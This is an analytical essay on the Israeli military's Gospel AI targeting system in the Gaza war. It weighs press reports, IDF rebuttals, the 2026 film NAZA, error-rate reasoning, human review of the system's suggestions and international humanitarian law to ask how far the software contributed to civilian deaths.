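In May 2021, the supposed first AI war, the IDF bombed more slowly than it had in 2012 or in 2008–09, when neither Gospel nor the Targets Directorate existed. This makes it hard to credit the software for a high strike rate, which also depends on an air force's aircraft, munitions and orders. A faster supply of targets raises the rate only when the air force would otherwise run out of them.

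The sources said that in earlier wars the air force, striking 100 to 200 targets a day, ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. The 2021 shortage is hard to reconcile with the IDF's account of that operation, since a senior officer had boasted that new targets would let it fight for as long as it needed to. The IDF used Gospel in that operation, but if the sources are right, the system did not prevent the shortage.

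Abraham asked why the IDF had still not run out of targets after nearly two months in 2023, and suggested that the answer "may lie" in Gospel. Another answer, also in his reporting, is that the IDF had changed what counted as a target. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If each member's home became a possible target, the IDF would have twenty times as many targets as it struck in May 2021, enough for 70 days at the 2023 rate. Software may have been essential for finding so many homes, but a person had to decide that a junior member's home was worth bombing.

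Ynetnews reported that the Targets Directorate produced an average of about 150 new targets a day in the autumn of 2023. At that rate, it would have produced about 5,250 in 35 days, roughly a third of the 15,000. Unless the Ynetnews figure leaves out a lot of real-time targeting, most of the targets came from the existing bank or from other units.

The death tolls also support this. In May 2021, 256 Palestinians died while the IDF struck 1,500 targets, about one death for every six targets. By 11 November 2023 the UN had counted 11,078 deaths, about three for every four targets. The comparison is rough because the later figure includes people who died in shelling and ground fighting. But the IDF used Gospel in both wars, so having the software can't by itself explain a fourfold increase in deaths per target. More likely causes are the changes Abraham's sources described in warnings, in how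 many civilian deaths were acceptable and in whose homes to bomb, although the IDF may also have relied on Gospel more heavily in 2023.

### The IDF's reply and the Guardian's follow-up

The IDF told +972 Magazine that it follows international law and "attacks military targets and does not attack civilians", and that Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians. The IDF did not answer questions about specific attacks. It said it had warned people at or near targets in more than 25,000 live phone conversations, and had sent millions of recorded calls, text messages and leaflets. The reply, as printed, doesn't mention Gospel.

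Some of the sources agreed with part of this defence, saying that Hamas deliberately endangers civilians, tries to stop them from evacuating, and designed its tunnels to exploit the buildings and people above.

The Guardian published a report based on its own sources on 1 December 2023. The sources said the Targets Directorate had helped build a database of 30,000 to 40,000 suspected militants, and that systems such as Gospel had played a critical role in drawing up lists of people the IDF could assassinate. This goes further than +972 Magazine's report, in which Gospel recommends homes, and conflicts with the IDF's later statement that Gospel deals with physical objects. Lavender did not become widely known until April 2024, so the sources may have credited Gospel with work that Lavender did. Alternatively, the two systems may have been less separate than the IDF says.

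A former senior military source also told the newspaper about an algorithm that estimates how many civilians remain in a building shortly before a strike and shows the result as green, yellow or red. This estimate is separate from the task of finding the building to strike.

### The film *NAZA*

Abraham returned to the subject with Rachel Szor in *NAZA*, a documentary that premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *'NAZA'* that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years, at night, on rooftops in Tel Aviv. One described hundreds of cases in which he listened to families going about their lives and then cleared the strike on their home. The directors conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, quotes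 an officer in the film who speaks of "mass killing on an industrial scale".

These 24 witnesses may include some of the seven from 2023, because Abraham and Szor had already published some of the testimony in their earlier investigations. Adding the two numbers could therefore count some people twice.

The film has added little to the public record on Gospel. The debate about its AI claims has mostly concerned the targeting of people rather than buildings. According to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), the IDF singled out for denial the allegation that AI had autonomously generated tens of thousands of human targets. Lavender is the only system named in the seven-point rebuttal that Ben Kimon reported. Screen Daily reported that the film describes a "15% error rate" as acceptable. That figure can't be used to measure Gospel's accuracy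 without knowing which tool it refers to and what counted as an error. Abraham told the magazine that mistakes were not the issue, because the killing he objects to happened "with full knowledge".

The testimony matters more as evidence about the rules for using Gospel. In its rebuttal, the IDF said it had never approved a strike in which it expected 500 civilian deaths "or anything close to that number". This may not contradict the 2023 claim about "hundreds" of expected deaths, depending on how many hundreds the source meant. The IDF also denied that an evacuation warning allows commanders to disregard civilians who stay behind, and said its assessments after strikes had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

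Much of the IDF's response was about the witnesses. In its first statement, on 11 September, the IDF said that nobody could verify who they were or whether they had served. By 1 October it argued that they were junior intelligence personnel who had seen only the early stages of targeting. According to i24NEWS, the IDF also complained in its published response that the film gave no dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes it described, and that the filmmakers had declined to give it a copy. The IDF had based its reply on a representative's account of a public screening, press reports and the filmmakers' statements.

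The Guardian, which produced the film and put it online for free on 7 December 2026, disputes the claim that the witnesses saw only the early stages. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), the newspaper says some of them took part in several stages, including the final approval of strikes. It also says it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. If some witnesses did take part in later stages, the IDF's objection doesn't apply to them, though outsiders can't tell which parts of the testimony are theirs.

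## Where the accounts conflict and what the evidence shows

The IDF and its critics agree that Gospel recommends targets and a person decides whether to attack. For that reason, even Human Rights Watch, a severe critic, does not call it an autonomous weapon. The two sides disagree about how much work the software leaves for that person and how much it contributed to the number of deaths.

### Finished targets or leads

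Noah Sylvia, who wrote both of RUSI's commentaries on Gospel, doubted early in the war that the system could do what the press said. To produce finished targets, a program would have to take in many formats of data, weigh how relevant and reliable each item was, combine the result with existing records and write a usable target profile. On some accounts it would also have to estimate civilian deaths. In the first commentary, Sylvia accepted that this may be technically feasible, but thought it unlikely that a military would trust software with so much in combat, especially software that reportedly gave no reasons for its choices. Sylvia thought it much more likely that Gospel found patterns in the data and marked places that deserved attention, and that people then built the targets.

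A year later, The Washington Post described a system in between these accounts. Soldiers use Gospel, which sits on top of hundreds of predictive algorithms, to query "the pool", a database that holds all of Israel's military intelligence. The algorithms output the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. These are more specific than an area of interest, but an analyst still has to vet them and a senior officer has to add them to the target bank.

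This design weakens part of Sylvia's argument, because no single program has to do everything. One image-recognition algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for a buried rocket. An umbrella system can collect the results of hundreds of such narrow tasks. Other software estimates how many civilians a strike might harm. In a second RUSI commentary, written about nine months into the war, Sylvia concedes that later reporting on Lavender "challenged many assumptions". Sylvia adds that even a tool that only finds correlations supports decisions, so analysts need to know how it reaches its results and how reliable they are.

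### What positive-unlabelled learning would mean

Human Rights Watch infers that Gospel "likely" uses positive-unlabelled learning, but the IDF has not confirmed this.

Suppose a district has 1,000 buildings and 50 of them hold weapons. Analysts have confirmed ten of these stores and don't know which of the other 990 buildings hold weapons. The software looks for patterns among the ten and finds that trucks visit eight of them at night. If the ten are typical, trucks also visit 32 of the 40 undiscovered stores at night. But they also visit 100 ordinary buildings, such as bakeries. The software flags all 132, and about three quarters of its flags are wrong.

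The list would be very useful to an analyst deciding where to look, because checking 132 buildings instead of 990 would turn up 32 of the 40 hidden stores. Bombing all 132 would be disastrous, because 100 of them would contain no store. How people use Gospel's output therefore matters more than whether it counts as a "target".

The method's error rate is also hard to measure. If the district held only 20 stores, ten would be undiscovered and trucks would visit about eight of those. The software would flag the same 132 buildings, but 124 of the flags would now be wrong. Its data can't distinguish the two situations because the error rate depends on the total number of stores, which nobody knows. The confirmed stores may also be atypical. If analysts found them because the drivers were careless, the software will mostly find other stores with careless drivers.

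Human Rights Watch says the algorithms' workings are impossible to verify. The Washington Post's sources say an analyst could partly check a prediction by double-clicking on it to see the information that led to it. In the Post's example, the analyst would see trucks but would still have to find out what they were carrying.

### How much checking people do

The IDF's rules require an analyst to examine each suggestion independently and a second officer to approve the target. The former intelligence officer quoted by +972 Magazine said the check did not need to take long. The Washington Post reported that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours, but it gave no average and no separate figure for Gospel. Three minutes might be enough to confirm a launcher that a drone had just filmed, but far too little to vet an apartment block.

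Sylvia argues that the number of targets makes it harder to believe that people thoroughly analysed each one. The staffing figures make this less clear. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers kept the target factory running around the clock early in the war. If each worked eight hours a day, they would have worked a total of 2,400 hours a day, or more than five and a half hours for each of the 429 targets the IDF was striking on an average day.

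But many of those soldiers had other work, and analysts also had to read the suggestions they rejected. If half the staff did the vetting and considered ten suggestions for every target struck, they had about 17 minutes for each suggestion. This estimate depends heavily on how many suggestions Gospel makes, which the IDF has not published.

Several of the most damaging reports about human review concern Lavender. Two people told The Washington Post that the IDF had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. +972 Magazine's claims of reviews lasting under a minute and of a 10% misidentification rate are also about Lavender. None of these figures can be applied to Gospel, because checking whether a man belongs to Hamas involves different evidence and different possible errors than checking what a building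 contains. Still, the reports are a reason not to assume that the IDF kept its peacetime rules once the war began.

Even an analyst with plenty of time may check suggestions poorly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. This happens partly because the output seems more neutral than a person's opinion. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people scrutinised automated outputs less closely and kept relying on them when other information contradicted them. An analyst who has seen the software correctly identify ten launchers in a row may look less closely at the eleventh suggestion and explain away a report that it is a water tank. More time would reduce haste and fatigue, but not necessarily this bias. One way to measure the bias would be to add known false suggestions to the queue and count how many the analysts approve.

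The people who built Gospel wanted to remove a human delay in producing targets. Yossi Sariel, who championed the system and commanded Unit 8200 from 2021, had written a book arguing that AI could "blast open" this "human bottleneck." Under Sariel and other intelligence leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, according to three of The Washington Post's sources. By October 2023, engineering and technology staff made up 60% of the unit, twice the share of a decade earlier. A faster process can still include a good check, but these changes left fewer people with the language skills or the standing to tell managers when the software was wrong.

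An internal audit found that some language-processing systems failed to understand key Arabic slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and one system could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. The Washington Post doesn't say whether either fault affected Gospel's recommendations.

Senior officers had less information than the analysts. The reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and a former senior official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew. This matters for the IDF's defence, which relies on several people checking the target in turn, because a commander can't be more sceptical of a machine's suggestion without knowing that it came from a machine.

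The IDF told the newspaper that claims that its AI endangers lives were "off the mark", and an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. The sources don't contradict the official on this point, but they criticize what the officer knew and how carefully anyone had checked.

### Software or policy

David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, says any fault in the targeting would lie in the rules that people set, not in malfunctioning machines. Sylvia reaches a similar conclusion, reasoning that the IDF had guided bombs with a range of warheads and watched Gaza more closely than almost any other war zone, so it could choose how much to destroy and foresee most of the civilian harm. The second RUSI commentary says that failures of accuracy or discrimination "must be blamed solely on human choices".

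There is good evidence that the IDF loosened its limits on civilian deaths. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, says the ratio in the current war rose to about 15 civilians for a single low-level Hamas member. The New York Times reported 20. Mimran's figure for 2014 is hard to reconcile with +972 Magazine's sources, who said that earlier limits for a senior figure were in the dozens, but all of these sources describe a large increase. The IDF denies ever giving automatic approval for a fixed number of deaths.

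Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, agrees that the leaders' intentions came first but argues that the leaders could not have carried them out on this scale without AI. The article retells an exchange reported in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the IDF's chief of staff, told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi said the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.

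The IDF's figures are consistent with this account. It struck about 750 targets a day in those two days and about 400 a day in the next three. The Washington Post also reported that the target bank ran low and that the IDF turned to Gospel, which could quickly generate "hundreds" more targets. Two people familiar with the operation said this let the bombing continue without interruption. But a few hundred targets would have lasted only a day or two at the IDF's rate of strikes, and the newspaper doesn't say how many Gospel generated over the whole war.

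Ben Daniel's argument works better for a military that requires an approved file for every strike, because that requirement limits how fast the air force can bomb unless something produces files faster. Ben Daniel writes that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The argument is too strong as a claim about destruction alone. Air forces flattened whole cities long before software could search intelligence files, and Netanyahu's reported order was to bomb without targets.

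By a rough estimate, if deaths per target had stayed at the May 2021 level, striking 15,000 targets in the first five weeks of the 2023 war would have killed about 2,560 people instead of the 11,078 the UN counted. So even if Gospel caused the entire increase in strikes, which probably far overstates its effect, that increase would not explain most of the deaths.

This estimate includes deaths from shelling and ground fighting. It also assumes that the software did not affect how deadly each strike was, though it may well have. Finding the homes of junior militants quickly makes it possible to bomb more homes with families inside. Some of The Washington Post's sources argued that automation enabled the higher limits on civilian deaths because it could produce so many low-level targets. Steven Feldstein, who studies AI in war at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also attributes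 the higher death toll to looser limits combined with faster targeting.

I think this is mostly a dispute between two different questions.

Omand addresses who is to blame, while Ben Daniel addresses what made the bombing possible. Software may have helped cause the deaths even though people chose the rules and bear the responsibility.

By 5 December 2026, 74,812 people had died and 176,423 had been injured in Gaza since 7 October 2023, according to medical sources cited by WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency, in *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026). WAFA says that 1,739 of the deaths came after the October 2025 ceasefire and that thousands of bodies remain under rubble. Gaza's health officials do not count civilians and fighters separately. The IDF disputed their figures for most of the war, but Israeli military officials reportedly accepted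 a toll of around 70,000 in January 2026, as Ben Daniel notes. No public figure shows how many people died in strikes on targets that Gospel suggested.

### What the law asks

The treaties on the conduct of war, which Israel has only partly ratified, don't mention artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch therefore applies the general rules of distinction and of taking all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm.

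On distinction, it regards Gospel as in effect a tool for deciding which structures are civilian and which are military. Machine-learning software derives its criteria from its training data, and these may differ from the legal criteria. In the example of the weapons stores, the software looks for trucks at night, while the legal test is whether the building makes an effective contribution to military action. The IDF responds that the analyst applies the legal test and Gospel only suggests where to look.

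Human Rights Watch concludes that Israeli forces would be violating the laws of war, and possibly committing war crimes, if they acted on the tools' recommendations without enough scrutiny and civilians were harmed. It could not document when or where the IDF used the tools, and it relies on press reports for the claim that scrutiny was poor, so its case against Gospel depends on how reliable those reports are.

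Its case on precautions has more detailed evidence, but that evidence concerns other software. A soldier told The Washington Post about a planned bombing campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated what share of residents remained by counting the people in a district from phone signals and dividing by its normal population. A building with an estimated occupancy of 25% or less got a green light, meaning a commander could consider bombing it.

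Suppose 1,000 people normally live in a district and phones suggest that 250 remain. A building with 40 residents would get a green light, with ten people expected inside. The real number could be anywhere from zero to 40, because the formula applies the district's average to every building. The phone count also misses children without phones and anyone whose battery is flat, and Israel had cut Gaza's power lines. These errors could make a strike unlawful even if Gospel had correctly identified a weapons store in the building.

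The IDF says it assesses each strike separately, which is how the rule of proportionality works. Ben Daniel objects that once a military produces targets by the thousand, examining strikes one at a time "tells us almost nothing about the result". If commanders approve 1,000 strikes and expect each to kill four civilians, they have accepted 4,000 deaths without anyone having to decide whether 4,000 is acceptable.

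A defender of the IDF could reply that this is a complaint about the law, and that other rules deal with a war as a whole. South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, for example, raises the question of whether software made crucial decisions about bombing targets, according to The Washington Post. But that defense holds only if the individual assessments were real. In the first commentary, Sylvia said military lawyers had to sign off on every target, even if there were hundreds in a day. In the second, Sylvia considers it unlikely that a lawyer rigorously examined every strike, and suggests that legal advice may sometimes have meant checking that the predicted deaths fell within a preset limit. The United States used a similar cut-off in Iraq and Afghanistan, though Sylvia says Western militaries tolerated far fewer civilian deaths.

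Adam Raz, an Israeli historian, has interviewed soldiers and commanders about Unit 8200's AI and has an essay on Gospel in a 2026 volume from the Open University of Israel. The Washington Post reported his calculation that the IDF was hitting roughly two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. At that rate it would hit 2,880 targets in a full day, more than the IDF said it struck in the first five days of the war, so the figure must describe short bursts. Commanders could have approved many of the targets days earlier, so the figure doesn't show that they had only 30 seconds to decide. But striking at that pace makes it much harder to do a good final check for civilians who have just arrived.

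Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies military technology, told Brumfiel in 2023 that the attack seemed to aim at the greatest possible devastation of Gaza, and asked how that could be explained if the system worked as the IDF claimed. UN satellite analysis cited by Ben Daniel found that about 193,000 buildings, some 78% of all structures in Gaza, had been damaged or destroyed by July 2025. The analysis can't show how many of these buildings Gospel suggested as targets, or whether any particular strike was unlawful, but it seriously weakens the argument that better targeting limited the overall harm. Ben Daniel adds that precision can encourage more bombing, because leaders find accurate strikes easier to justify.

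Under the duty to take precautions, the total number of civilian deaths can bear on the assessment of a single strike. If a hundred strikes have killed twice as many civilians as planners predicted, a commander can't reasonably rely on the same method for the next one. In mid-2024, Sylvia saw no sign that the IDF was learning from its strikes in this way. The IDF has since said that its assessments led to reviews of hundreds of incidents, but it hasn't said whether any findings changed how Gospel suggests targets.
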